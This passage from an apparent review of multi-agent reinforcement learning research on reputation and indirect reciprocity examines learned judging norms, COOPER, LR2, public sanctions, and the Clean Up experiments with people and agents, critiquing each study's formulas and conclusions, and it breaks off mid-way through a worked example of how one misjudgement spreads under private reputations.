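Anastassacos and colleagues also let their tabular Q-learners judge one another. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent judged both players. It saw each player's action and the reputation of that player's partner, then gave each player a reputation of 0 or 1. Each agent's Q-table had extra entries for these decisions, so an agent could learn any of the 16 second-order norms.

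Exploration probably made the judgements much noisier than in the earlier experiment, where the central observer made a mistake 0.1% of the time. If the 10% exploration rate also applied to judging, judges gave the label they considered worse about 5% of the time.

Without any remedy, the agents quickly learned not to cooperate with anyone, which also made it impossible to learn how to judge. If nobody acts on reputations, a judgement has no effect on anyone's payoff, so a learner cannot tell a useful norm from a useless one.

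Anastassacos and colleagues then tried the two remedies that had worked under stern judging: fixed discriminators and an intrinsic reward based on how an agent would fare against a copy of itself. The table compares the results at a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1.

| Remedy | Stern judging set by the designer | Norms learned by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hardly any cooperation | No cooperation |
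| Fixed discriminators | High cooperation with 20% fixed | 30% cooperation among learners with 50% fixed |
| Intrinsic reward | Up to 75% cooperation | Better than fixed agents alone, but inconsistent |
| Both | At least 90% cooperation with 5% fixed | 80% cooperation with 50% fixed |

Learning to judge made the problem much harder. Even with both remedies and ten times the share of fixed agents, cooperation was lower than when the designer set the norm.

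### Why the agents learned image scoring

In the most successful setting, the learners became discriminators and, 75% of the time, settled on image scoring as their norm. This is surprising, because under image scoring a selfish agent has as much reason to help bad partners as good ones. When Chiva Gil imposed image scoring on 500 tabular Q-learners, cooperation collapsed.

Image scoring has an important advantage over stern judging early in training, when reputations are still close to random. If half of all recipients are good regardless of how they have behaved, a donor under stern judging becomes good half the time whether it helps or refuses, much as on Ren and colleagues' lattice, so its new reputation doesn't show whether it helped. Image scoring avoids this problem because it ignores the recipient's reputation. Anastassacos and colleagues similarly note that a reputation based only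 on an agent's own actions was enough to guide the learners.

This explains why image scoring could get cooperation started, but not why individual judges learned it, since a judge's own payoff barely depends on how informative its labels are. Chance alone also seems insufficient. Image scoring, stern judging, simple standing and shunning differ only in how they judge donors who meet a bad recipient. If judges had learned the other two entries correctly and filled in these two at random, they would have learned image scoring only a quarter of the time.

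The fixed agents may have influenced the norm directly. If the program drew judges from the whole population, these agents made half of the judgements. But Anastassacos and colleagues don't say how the fixed agents judged, so it's hard to know how much of the norm the learners discovered by themselves.

The fixed agents must also have protected image scoring from its main weakness. Normally, discriminators start helping everyone, a good score loses its value, and agents do better by defecting. Here, half of the population always discriminated, so helping would still be worth about 1.5 points more than refusing (0.99 × 0.5 × 5 − 1) even if every learner helped unconditionally.

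That calculation still gives learners a reason to help bad partners, so it doesn't explain why they discriminated. The intrinsic reward may have contributed to the discrimination. An agent with a good reputation imagines meeting a copy of itself that also has a good reputation, so its intrinsic reward is higher if its policy is to help good partners. How it treats bad partners makes no difference in the imagined encounter.

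Anastassacos and colleagues call the combination of image scoring and discrimination a stable equilibrium. That may be true of their assisted population, but Geng and colleagues' theorem implies that it isn't true of selfish learners who all choose freely how to treat bad partners.

### COOPER: private scores trained by game rewards

Song and colleagues developed COOPER, a deep reinforcement learning method that learns to judge without fixed agents or intrinsic rewards. Ren and colleagues' method, LR2, also learns to judge but makes reputation part of the reward. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) study how opinions spread among agents that judge by a fixed rule, and they name COOPER and LR2 as the closest earlier methods.

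COOPER largely avoids the judges' incentive problem by making reputations private. Each agent keeps its own score for every other agent, from −1 to 1, and uses these scores when deciding how to act. A judge with inaccurate scores therefore makes worse decisions itself. Agents share their scores with their neighbours on a social network, but the program pairs them at random to play.

Each agent has three trainable parts:

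- **The gossip module** combines the agent's scores with those of its neighbours.
- **The policy** chooses an action based on the resulting scores, including an estimate of the agent's own reputation.
- **The interaction module** updates the partner's score after the game, using the actions of both players in their last two encounters with each other.

An agent uses them in that order at each step. None of them starts with any information about what a high or low score means.

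Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the agent is from what the designer wants:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{env}} + \lambda_{\text{conf}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} + \lambda_{\text{ent}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$$

The first term trains the agent to earn more in the game, as in PPO, on which COOPER builds. The second, the conformity term, measures how far the gossip module's scores are from the average of the neighbours' scores, and the third encourages exploration. The λs are weights. Song and colleagues set the conformity weight to 0.5 when a COOPER agent joined a population with an existing norm. They set it to zero in self-play, where all agents were learning together, so nothing in the loss rewarded those agents for agreeing.

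Game rewards can train the policy and the two modules that produce the scores, because the policy takes those scores as its input. Training calculates how a small change in the scores would have altered the probability of the chosen action, then adjusts the modules as well as the policy. If a lower score for some partner would have made a profitable refusal more likely, training adjusts the modules to give lower scores in similar situations.

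The modules thus learn to produce scores useful to the agent itself. The loss doesn't account for how a shared score changes the behaviour of the neighbours who receive it, so it doesn't directly train agents to share scores that are useful to others.

Training also differs oddly from play. When an agent acts, its policy receives the scores from before the encounter. In training, the policy receives scores that the interaction module has already updated with the outcome of that encounter. Song and colleagues argue that this bases learning on the most relevant information, but it means that the policy trains on information it doesn't have when the agent acts.

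### COOPER's results in self-play

Song and colleagues ran most of their self-play experiments with ten agents, 50 steps per episode, a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3. The benefit is only 1.7 times the cost, which makes this game much less favorable to cooperation than the ones in the tabular experiments.

Cooperation was highest on scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many connections and most agents have few. It was lower on small-world networks, where agents are mostly linked to those near them, and lowest on fully connected networks. COOPER cooperated more than PPO on all three. Even in an easier game with a cost of 0.1, PPO ended in defection on a fully connected network. COOPER also cooperated in the Coin Game, but its advantage there was moderate.

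The comparison between COOPER and PPO doesn't isolate the effect of reputation. Song and colleagues gave both methods the same observations and training settings, and the PPO agents lacked only the reputation modules and the related loss. But one of those modules, the interaction module, is also the part of COOPER that reads the record of past encounters. Without it, the PPO agents may have been unable to practise direct reciprocity either.

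The results on scale-free networks also varied considerably with the set-up:

| Set-up | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 agents, all scores start at 0 | 73% |
| 30 agents | 40% |
| 60 agents | 34% |
| 10 agents, scores start at −1 | 56% |
| 10 agents, scores start at random | 48% |
| 10 agents, scores start at +1 | 38% |
| 10 agents that can misreport their scores | 47% |

Song and colleagues suspect that cooperation fell in larger populations because gossip took longer to spread. The average distance between two agents was about 1.6 links in the network of ten and about 3 in the network of 60. But on a fully connected network, gossip reaches everyone in one step, and cooperation there was the lowest of the three. The larger populations also had the same number of training steps as the small one, so they may have needed more.

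In the last row, agents could manipulate the scores they passed on. This made the judges' incentives worse, because an agent could keep an accurate score for itself and send its neighbours a different one.

Song and colleagues removed the modules one at a time to find out what each contributed. Removing gossip noticeably reduced cooperation, especially on scale-free networks, but did not eliminate it. Cooperation never emerged without the interaction module, because the agents could share opinions but had no way to base them on anyone's behaviour.

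Each pair met about five times per episode, and the interaction module stored their last two encounters, so an agent could respond to how a partner had treated it without information from third parties. Some of the cooperation is therefore probably direct reciprocity. Cooperation dropped without gossip, which suggests that information from others contributed too.

### Is the learned pattern a norm?

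On the fully connected network, all ten agents learned similar, strange behaviour. They tended to refuse partners they had just cooperated with and to help partners they had just defected against.

Song and colleagues describe the rules behind this pattern for two agents whose scores start at zero:

- An agent helps if its partner's score is above −0.3 and refuses if it is below −0.6. In between, the probability of helping rises with the score.
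- After helping, the agent lowers its partner's score by about 1. After refusing, it raises the score by about 1.

Two agents that follow these rules alternate between helping and refusing each other, starting with help. Each earns 0.2 points when they help and nothing when they refuse, for an average of 0.1 per encounter.

This pattern counts as a norm under Song and colleagues' definition, by which a norm has emerged if the agents' ways of assessing each other converge. It doesn't count if a norm is a rule that turns an agent's action into that agent's new reputation, because the partner's score here depends on what the judge did rather than on what the partner did. The score works as a reminder of whether the judge was generous last time, and so roughly of whose turn it is to be generous.

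As a result, the pattern offers little protection against defectors. Suppose one player always refuses. The other helps, lowers the score to −1, refuses, raises the score to 0, and helps again. The defector receives 0.5 points in every second encounter, an average of 0.25, two and a half times what it would earn by following the rules.

Song and colleagues claim that the learned policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. To support this, they check a single deviation, in which one agent refuses once when it should have helped. It earns 0.5 points in that encounter and loses 0.3 in the next, for a total of 0.2. Following the rules would have earned the same total, so refusing is slightly better if the agent discounts future rewards. Permanent defection is far more profitable, so the simplified rules are not an equilibrium. These calculations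 leave out gossip, as does Song and colleagues' own, and a persistent defector might earn less in the full system.

On the scale-free network, hubs behaved much like the agents on the fully connected network. Agents with few connections always helped except after mutual cooperation, when they helped only some of the time. Neither pattern resembles the leading eight, under which a donor that refuses to help a good recipient becomes bad and then loses help. COOPER shows that game rewards can train scores that raise cooperation, but it does not show that such training leads agents to a norm that punishes defectors.

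### Learning what the group disapproves of

Judges can also learn a common standard by watching each other. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) trained deep reinforcement learners that could punish one another, and made every punishment public.

They used two games that require agents to work and to agree on which work to do. In one, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries. Berries of a given colour grow faster the more patches that colour occupies, so the group does best by planting mostly one colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. Every agent would rather eat than spend time planting. In the other game, agents must clean up one of two kinds of pollution so that apples can grow. If they clean both kinds equally, no apples grow.

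Agents can zap each other with a beam. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards removes the target from the game for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. Agents also change colour according to the work they last did and turn grey when they eat, so others can often recognise a free-rider on sight.

Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would disapprove of another agent in a given situation. The classifier learns from a public record of every opportunity to zap another agent, which includes what the potential punisher saw and whether it zapped. The agent receives an intrinsic reward for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval and a penalty for zapping when it doesn't. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the reward.

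The public record allows agents to learn a common standard, and the intrinsic reward gives them a reason to enforce it. Agents with the classifier were better than ordinary deep learners at settling on one colour of berry or one kind of pollution, and they earned more reward in both games. These totals include losses from being zapped but exclude the intrinsic reward.

The total amount of zapping stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from whom the agents zapped. In the berry game, the classifier increased the risk of being zapped for free-riders and agents that planted the wrong colour, relative to agents that planted the dominant colour.

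Vinitsky and colleagues tested parts of the design in the cleaning game. When agents learned only from punishments they witnessed, each classifier had far fewer examples to learn from. These agents still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with a public record.

In the main experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues stopped the agents from learning how to judge after 50 million steps by freezing the classifier. When they let it continue learning, earnings rose sharply at first and then fell. This may be because agents rarely break a norm once it works, so the classifier gets few examples of violations and loses its ability to identify what to punish. Learned reputations could have the same problem, since a population that cooperates fully provides no examples of how to treat defectors.

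Vinitsky and colleagues' results don't transfer directly to indirect reciprocity, because their sanction, a zap, harms its target immediately, while a bad score does harm only if future partners already discriminate by score. On the other hand, zapping takes time that an agent could spend eating, whereas a donor that refuses to help a bad partner keeps the payoff it would have given up by helping.

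A similar reward could still be useful in the donation game. If judges earned a little for agreeing with the majority, a mutant with an unusual norm would earn less and could no longer spread by luck, as it does in Xu and colleagues' model. But the reward would protect whichever norm became common first, even one under which judges call everybody bad. In some of Vinitsky and colleagues' runs, the agents settled on planting blue berries, which none of them preferred, because chance patterns in early planting and punishment had trained their classifiers to label it acceptable.

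## Reputation built into the reward or the learning rule

Vinitsky and colleagues used an intrinsic reward to make agents punish behavior their group disapproves of. Other designers give agents an intrinsic reward for having a good reputation, even if nobody treats them better for it.

This changes what an experiment on cooperation can show. A selfish agent values a good reputation only for the help it brings. Suppose that a share *z* of the population discriminates, that all scores are visible, and that the designer adds *w* points to an agent's reward whenever it earns a good score. Towards a good partner, the value of helping minus the value of refusing is then

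$$\gamma z b - c + w.$$

With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and γ = 0.9, a selfish agent (*w* = 0) should help only if more than 22% of the others discriminate. An agent with *w* = 1.5 should help even if everyone else defects and ignores its score. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from the cooperation rate alone, but they can by switching off the intrinsic reward, because only agents that benefit from their partners' reactions will go on helping.

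### How LR2 uses reputation

Ren and colleagues ran this comparison with LR2, short for Learning with Reputation Reward, on their lattice of 400 deep learners. Each agent trains two separate networks with PPO. It uses one to choose whether to cooperate, based on its own and its neighbours' reputations, and the other to rate each neighbour. An agent's reputation *P*, a number from 0 to 1, is a running average of the ratings its neighbours give it.

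The agent then learns from this reward instead of its actual payoff:

$$\text{reward} = \big[\beta + (1-\beta)P\big] \times \text{payoff}$$

At β = 1, the agent is selfish. At β = 0.5, an agent with the worst reputation learns from half of what it earned, and one with a perfect reputation learns from all of it.

Because the multiplier is never greater than 1, LR2 reduces the payoff of agents with a bad reputation but gives no bonus for a good one. The multiplier also has no effect when the payoff is zero, so an agent surrounded by defectors gets nothing extra for being the only one to help.

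A short calculation shows how this can still favour cooperation. In a donation game where a share *x* of an agent's partners help, a helper with a perfect reputation gets *xb* − *c* per game. A defector with the worst reputation gets *xb*, of which the multiplier leaves β*xb*. Helping is better if

$$x > \frac{c}{(1-\beta)\,b}.$$

At β = 0, this is the same tipping point, *c*/*b*, that discriminators face under stern judging. The multiplier thus takes the place of discriminating partners, who would refuse to help a defector. But a defector in LR2 still collects its full payoff from the game, and the multiplier reduces only the signal it learns from.

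### Giving judges something to gain

LR2 also trains the judges, in five steps:

1. The agents play, and each rates its neighbours.
2. Each agent updates its acting network, using rewards that include its reputation.
3. The agents play again with their updated behaviour.
4. Each agent compares how well it did with a particular neighbour to how well it did with its neighbours on average.
5. It adjusts its rating network towards ratings that led its neighbours to learn behaviour that benefits it.

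This gives a judge a stake in its ratings, which it lacks in an ordinary donation game, because each rating affects what a neighbour learns and the judge plays that neighbour again at every step.

The formula Ren and colleagues print for the judge's reward cannot be quite right, because it sums the differences between each neighbour's game and the average game over all the neighbours, and that sum is always zero. The program presumably used each neighbour's difference separately, as their description suggests.

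The judges learned to tell cooperators from defectors. By the end of training, defectors had an average reputation below 0.1, while cooperators still averaged about 0.75 in the runs with the highest temptation to defect. Cooperation fell at the start of training, when ratings carried little information, and recovered once the judges had learned to give defectors low ratings.

### With and without the multiplier

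Ren and colleagues compared LR2 with two alternatives. In one, agents still rated each other and could see reputations, but β was set to 1, so reputation did not affect their reward. In the other, the baseline, agents saw only their neighbours' past actions.

In all these games, each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The first number under each game is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and the second is what that cooperator gets. In the snowdrift game, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is the better reply to a defector.

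| | Prisoner's dilemma (1.1, −0.1) | Prisoner's dilemma (1.3, −0.3) | Snowdrift (1.1, 0.1) | Snowdrift (1.3, 0.3) | Stag hunt (0.9, −0.1) | Stag hunt (0.7, −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Reputation observed only | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LR2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The easier prisoner's dilemma is a donation game with a benefit 11 times the cost. Selfish agents that could see reputations cooperated 95% of the time in it, so seeing reputations was enough to produce cooperation. In the harder game, the benefit is 4.3 times the cost, and the same agents never cooperated. LR2's 98% cooperation rate in that game therefore depends entirely on the multiplier.

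Reputation could still be useful to a selfish learner at that ratio. Agents on the lattice can't treat each neighbour differently, so they have little reason to protect a reputation, and the multiplier makes up for this weak incentive.

### How strong the multiplier has to be

Cooperation is very sensitive to β. The table compares the share of helping partners the formula requires with the cooperation rates Ren and colleagues measured. The required share is for a temptation *T* of 1.33 and assumes that an exploited cooperator gets −0.33.

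| β | Helpers required | Cooperation at *T* = 1.30 | *T* = 1.33 | *T* = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 62% | 82% | 55% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 83% | 15% | 4% | 0% |

Each episode starts with about half the agents cooperating, which is roughly the share required at β = 0.5 but well below the share required at β = 0.7. The match is only approximate because the calculation assumes perfect ratings and ignores the lattice, where cooperators can do better by clustering.

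LR2 also depends on nearly every agent having the multiplier. Ren and colleagues replaced some agents with ones rewarded only with game payoffs. At *T* = 1.30, cooperation fell from 82% to 35% when these made up 10% of the population, and to zero when they made up 30%. A fall this large means many of the remaining LR2 agents stopped cooperating too. This is a serious weakness in an open system, where a designer can't choose the rewards that other people's agents are trained on.

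Cooperation also depended on the number of partners. It was 1% or less with eight neighbours instead of four, and 97% with three neighbours at *T* = 1.30. Agents that met random opponents instead of fixed neighbours cooperated at least 98% of the time if they faced one or four per round, and never if they faced eight.

Ren and colleagues argue that LR2 works partly by letting cooperators form clusters, which expand once the judges have learned to identify defectors. Their pictures of the lattice show such clusters. But clustering can't be essential, because agents cooperated more with four random opponents, where clusters can't form, than with four fixed neighbours.

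The result for a single random opponent is hard to explain. A judge with one opponent has no average to compare that opponent with, so according to the description above, the judge has nothing to learn from. Either the program trained judges differently in that setting, or the agents cooperated for some other reason.

### How far judges should agree

An agent's neighbours may give it different ratings. To bring these ratings closer together, LR2 subtracts a penalty from each judge's reward. The penalty is a weight μ times the squared difference between the judge's ratings and those that others gave the same agents.

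Ren and colleagues tried values of the weight μ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Cooperation was highest at μ = 0.2 for every temptation they tested. At the strongest temptation, *T* = 1.37, cooperation was lowest at μ = 1, even lower than with no pressure to agree (μ = 0).

A likely reason is that judges can agree on wrong ratings. If most of them give defectors middling ratings early in training, a judge that learns to give lower ones is penalized for disagreeing. It can still learn to do this if the penalty's weight is small and low ratings make its neighbours behave better. With a large weight, copying the others is safer, and whichever ratings became common first are likely to persist.

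### Does the multiplier punish well-regarded helpers?

Song and colleagues argue that LR2's reward has a design flaw. The multiplier applies to losses as well as gains, so an agent with a good reputation loses more than one with a bad reputation when its help goes unreturned. They consider such encounters common while a norm is still forming, and think the larger losses discourage agents from helping.

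Their comparison used a donation game with a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1. These are the rewards at β = 0.5:

| Outcome | Payoff | Reward at *P* = 0 | Reward at *P* = 0.5 | Reward at *P* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps, partner refuses | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.075 | −0.1 |
| Both help | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Refuses, partner helps | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Both refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

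With LR2, an agent with a perfect reputation loses twice as much from unreturned help as an agent with the worst one. The larger loss is the same as a selfish agent would bear, and the multiplier halves it for agents with the worst reputation. This is odd, but it doesn't make a good agent worse off than it would be without LR2.

Gains grow by the same factor. If a share *x* of partners help, a helper earns 0.5*x* − 0.1 on average, so a better reputation increases its reward whenever more than 20% of partners help. When agents act at random, half of them help and a helper averages 0.15, so a perfect reputation raises its reward from 0.075 to 0.15. The objection therefore applies to a population already close to universal defection, where LR2 makes recovery harder, but not to agents acting at random, as they usually do when training begins.

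Ren and colleagues' results also suggest that enlarged losses are not decisive. LR2 reached 98% cooperation in a game where an exploited cooperator lost 0.3 and the benefit-to-cost ratio was slightly lower than in Song and colleagues' comparison.

LR2 did worse than COOPER when Song and colleagues ran both, but they used a different version of LR2. Their reputations ranged from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so at β = 0.5 the multiplier fell to zero for an agent with the worst reputation. Such an agent gets zero reward whatever it does, so it can't learn from its rewards. This may have hurt LR2 more than the enlarged losses did. Neither group tested a multiplier that leaves losses unchanged, which would show how much enlarging them matters.

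Apart from this objection, there is a more basic limit: the multiplier in the original reward withholds too little from defectors. Song and colleagues used a cost of 0.1 for this comparison because LR2 performs poorly in harder games, whereas most of their other experiments used 0.3. At a cost of 0.1, mutual help yields 0.2. Under the original reward at β = 0.5, a defector with the worst reputation that exploits a helper would learn from a reward of 0.25, so defection would look better even if everyone else helped and the judges made no mistakes. With the wider range of reputations, the multiplier could withhold the whole reward, but at least 60% of partners would still have to help before helping became worthwhile.

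### People and agents in Clean Up

Reputation can also be built into a reward as a penalty rather than a multiplier on payoffs. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) penalizes deep reinforcement learning agents for contributing less than their group, and compares them with people playing the same game.

In the game Clean Up, five players move around a small grid with an orchard at one end and a river at the other. Each apple is worth one point to the player who collects it. Apples grow back more slowly as the river becomes more polluted, and players cannot pick any while cleaning it. Players can also fine one another at a cost to themselves.

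In Clean Up, unlike in the donation game, everyone can eat the apples that a clean river produces, so players cannot refuse to help a particular free-rider. Apart from fines, they have no direct way to treat someone with a good reputation better than someone with a bad one.

McKee and colleagues therefore gave their agents a reason to care. Let *h* be an agent's recent amount of cleaning and *h̄* the average for its group. On top of its points from the game, the agent receives

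$$r_{\text{intrinsic}} = -\,w_{\text{below}}\max(\bar h - h,\,0)\;-\;w_{\text{above}}\max(h - \bar h,\,0).$$

The weights varied between agents, from 2.4 to 3.0 for falling below the average and from 0.16 to 0.20 for being above it. An agent therefore loses reward for having a worse record than its peers, and loses a little for doing more than its share. The norm is top-down because the designer decided that cleaning counts. Like image scoring, it ignores who benefits.

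This reward is never positive. If nobody cleans, every agent is exactly average and the intrinsic reward is zero, so it gives no one an incentive to start. But if one agent happens to clean for a single step, its *h* rises to 1 and the average rises to 0.2. With typical weights of 2.7 and 0.18, the cleaner loses 0.14 points on that step and each of the other four loses 0.54. They can reduce this loss by cleaning too, which gives them an incentive to follow the first agent.

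### What happened when players could recognise each other

The human experiment involved 120 people in groups of five. Each group played seven rounds in which players had different colours and could see bars showing how much everyone had cleaned. They also played seven anonymous rounds, in which a player's companions all looked alike and each player could see only their own bar. Half the groups played the anonymous rounds first. McKee and colleagues paid participants half a penny per point on top of a fixed fee.

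Each condition had its own population of 120 agents, and these agents also played in groups of five. The table gives the average per round.

| | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | People, anonymous | People, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned by the group | 339 | 604 | 982 | 1,227 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 299 | 422 | 337 | 396 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
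| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

People played rounds twice as long as the agents' and their apples grew back more readily, so only the changes between conditions can be compared across the two groups. Being identifiable raised earnings by 78% for the agents and 25% for people, and it raised cleaning by 41% for the agents and 18% for people.

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same experiment as the earlier paper rather than a replication of it. According to a note on its first page, the methods and quantitative results are identical and only the interpretation is new. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence, from one set of participants.

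Hughes and colleagues claim only that their model reproduces the difference between the conditions, not that reputation necessarily explains why people cooperated in this game. They describe the agents' motive as competitive altruism, in which people compete to appear more generous than others because this makes them attractive partners.

They go too far, however, in concluding that anonymity destroys cooperation among people. Anonymous groups still earned 80% as much as identifiable ones. One reason may be that a player can gain by cleaning even when few others do. In the human data, a player who cleaned while the other four mostly didn't collected about 150 apples, compared with 110 for each player when nobody did much cleaning. Free-riding was tempting when the rest of the group was already cleaning. A free-rider among four cleaners collected 466 apples, while each player in a group of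 five cleaners collected 372.

Concern for reputation probably played a part. On a seven-point scale, people's average concern about what others thought of their cleaning was 4.0 in the identifiable rounds and 1.8 in the anonymous ones. But the bars also showed players whether anyone was already cleaning the river, which would help even a group that didn't care about reputation. The bars also made it easier to work out whom to fine.

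Anonymity directly weakened the agents' reward for cleaning, as well as changing the information they had. The intrinsic reward depends on the group's average, which the program calculated from incomplete data in the anonymous condition. McKee and colleagues describe leaving out agents more than nine squares away, while Hughes and colleagues describe adding noise. If distant agents were left out, an agent in the orchard would often escape the penalty for not cleaning, because the agents that were cleaning were too far away to be counted. The agents' improvement in the identifiable condition therefore shows that this intrinsic reward works when it is calculated from good data, but not that the agents came to value being recognised.

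The size of the intrinsic reward is also unclear. Hughes and colleagues report that it was small next to the game reward by the end of training, and that it mainly helped agents discover that cleaning is worthwhile. But an agent's record of cleaning fades by only 3% per step, so under the printed formula, a single step of cleaning would eventually take about 18 points from each of the other four agents if they never cleaned, while an apple is worth 1. The penalties could have stayed small only if the agents kept their cleaning very even or the program scaled the reward down.

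### Did they really take turns?

Both papers emphasise how the groups organised their cleaning, and conclude that people and agents took turns rather than dividing the river into territories.

The turn-taking score is based on the order in which players enter the river. It is 0 if one player does all the cleaning and 1 if all five rotate perfectly. If each entry were equally likely to be by any of the five, regardless of who went before, the score would be 0.59, a useful benchmark that neither paper gives. In that case, one entry in five would repeat the previous player, 16% would come after a gap of one entry, and so on.

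Identifiable agents scored 0.75, well above that benchmark, so they took turns. Identifiable people scored 0.62, barely above it. The difference from their anonymous score of 0.58 is statistically clear but small. People's true benchmark may be somewhat lower, because some players enter the river more often than others, but the evidence that they took turns is weak.

Groups that took turns more earned more. In a statistical analysis, McKee and colleagues attributed to turn-taking 124 of the 265 extra points that agents earned when they were identifiable, and 71 of the 245 that people earned. This is a correlation, so groups with more willing cleaners may simply have had both more turns and more apples.

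Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn than keeping to separate territories. A cleaner's return to the orchard is a reliable signal for another agent to go and clean, because the others can expect the apples to dwindle soon unless someone replaces the cleaner. But five agents exploring at random are very unlikely to stay within five separate territories long enough to learn that this works.

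The intrinsic reward could explain the agents' turn-taking more simply. An agent's record of cleaning loses half its value in about 23 steps, after which the agent starts to fall behind whoever has cleaned since. To avoid penalties, all the agents have to clean briefly and often, which is close to taking turns. A cleaning record that decayed much more slowly would help to separate the two explanations, because agents could then clean for long stretches without the others falling behind permanently.

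### Reputation that changes how often agents explore

Two recent models build reputation into the learning process. Both use tabular Q-learners on a lattice, where each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. In both models, an agent's reputation score rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects.

In Li, Zhu and colleagues' *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), reputation determines how often an agent tries a random action. Scores run from 0 to 100. If *D* is the difference between an agent's score and its neighbours' average, divided by 100, the agent's exploration rate is

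$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_0^{\,1+\tanh(\eta D)}.$$

With a baseline rate ε₀ of 2% and η = 1, an agent 50 points below its neighbours explores about 12% of the time, and an agent 50 points above them explores about 0.3% of the time. A negative η reverses the pattern, and η = 0 gives every agent the baseline rate.

Cooperation increased when low-scoring agents explored more and decreased when they explored less. Li and colleagues explain that exploration gives agents with bad reputations a chance to recover, while agents with good reputations avoid damaging theirs by accident if they explore less. Part of the effect is mechanical, because half of all random actions are cooperative. The low-scoring agent in the example would cooperate about 6% of the time even if it always preferred to defect, while the high-scoring agent would defect by accident less than 0.2% of the time.

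The main experiments, however, also rewarded agents for their scores. Reputation was scaled to the same maximum as the game payoff and given 60% of the weight in the reward. When defecting against a cooperator earned 1.6, an agent with a perfect score received 3.84 points per step for its reputation alone, while a defector with a score of zero received 2.56 for exploiting four cooperators. With these rewards, agents need little or no help from others to prefer a good reputation.

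Li and colleagues also ran the model without counting reputation towards the reward. The exploration rule still produced more cooperation than a fixed exploration rate, but markedly less than when reputation counted. When reputation was the whole reward, nearly all agents cooperated however strong the temptation to defect, as one would expect. At intermediate weights, cooperation settled at about 60% over a wide range of temptations, with high-scoring cooperators and low-scoring defectors alternating in a checkerboard pattern.

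Without the payment, reputation creates no incentive in this model. An agent's table records only its own last action, so it can't treat a neighbour differently because of that neighbour's score, and a good score doesn't bring anyone more help. The score only controls how noisy the agent's behaviour is.

### Reputation that changes whose payoffs count

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, use reputation to set how much weight an agent gives to its neighbours' results. Let *r* be the average reputation of an agent's neighbours, from 0 to 1. The agent learns from

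$$\text{reward} = (1-r)\times\text{own payoff} + r\times\text{neighbours' average payoff}.$$

Among neighbours with bad reputations it is selfish. Among neighbours with perfect reputations, it learns only from how well they do.

The game is a donation game with a cost of *c* and a benefit of 1 + *c*, and each agent's payoff is an average over its four games. Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by *c* and raises each neighbour's by (1 + *c*)/4, because the agent is one of that neighbour's four partners. The reward for cooperating minus the reward for defecting is therefore

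$$-(1-r)\,c + r\,\frac{1+c}{4},$$

which is positive if *r* > 4*c*/(1 + 5*c*). At a cost of 0.1, the neighbours need an average reputation of only 0.27. At 0.42 they need 0.54.

In the simulations, populations could reach full cooperation at costs of up to about 0.42, where the benefit is 3.4 times the cost. Slightly above that, cooperation collapsed. At 0.47, some runs ended in universal defection and others at about 80% cooperation, depending on whether enough cooperators happened to form a cluster early. Inside a cluster, reputations are high enough to make cooperating the better choice, so the cluster can grow.

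In Zhao and colleagues' formula, agents add their neighbours' payoffs to their own reward, whatever those neighbours did, which makes the agents partly altruistic. Zhao and colleagues present this as cooperation without direct incentives, in which reputation changes only how agents use social information. The formula doesn't support that description, because an agent using its neighbours as a source of information would look at which actions paid off for them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that reputation modifies the reward signal.

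An agent's own score is never part of its reward. A good score could still bring the agent help by making its neighbours more altruistic. But the agents' tables record only how many cooperators are nearby, not anyone's reputation, so an agent can't deliberately build up its score when that would be most useful.

It is also unclear how much of the cooperation depends on reputation. By the same calculation, cooperating is the better choice at any cost below one third when agents put a fixed weight of one half on their neighbours' payoffs and use no scores.

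## Private opinions, errors and the choice of partners

Most of the experiments with fixed norms use public reputations. If an observer misjudges an agent, everyone sees the same wrong score, and the agent's next act often corrects it. With private reputations, a mistake can leave two agents disagreeing about a third. Under some norms, the disagreement then spreads to their opinions of other agents.

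### How one mistake spreads

Suppose all agents use stern judging and consider each other good, except that Ben misread something Cara did and now thinks she is bad. Ana and Ben both see the next four encounters correctly, but they draw opposite conclusions about every donor.

| Encounter | Ana's opinion of the donor | Ben's opinion of the donor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dov helps Cara | good | bad |
| 2. Eli helps Dov | good | bad |
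| 3. Ben refuses Dov | bad | good |
| 4. Ana refuses Ben | good | bad |

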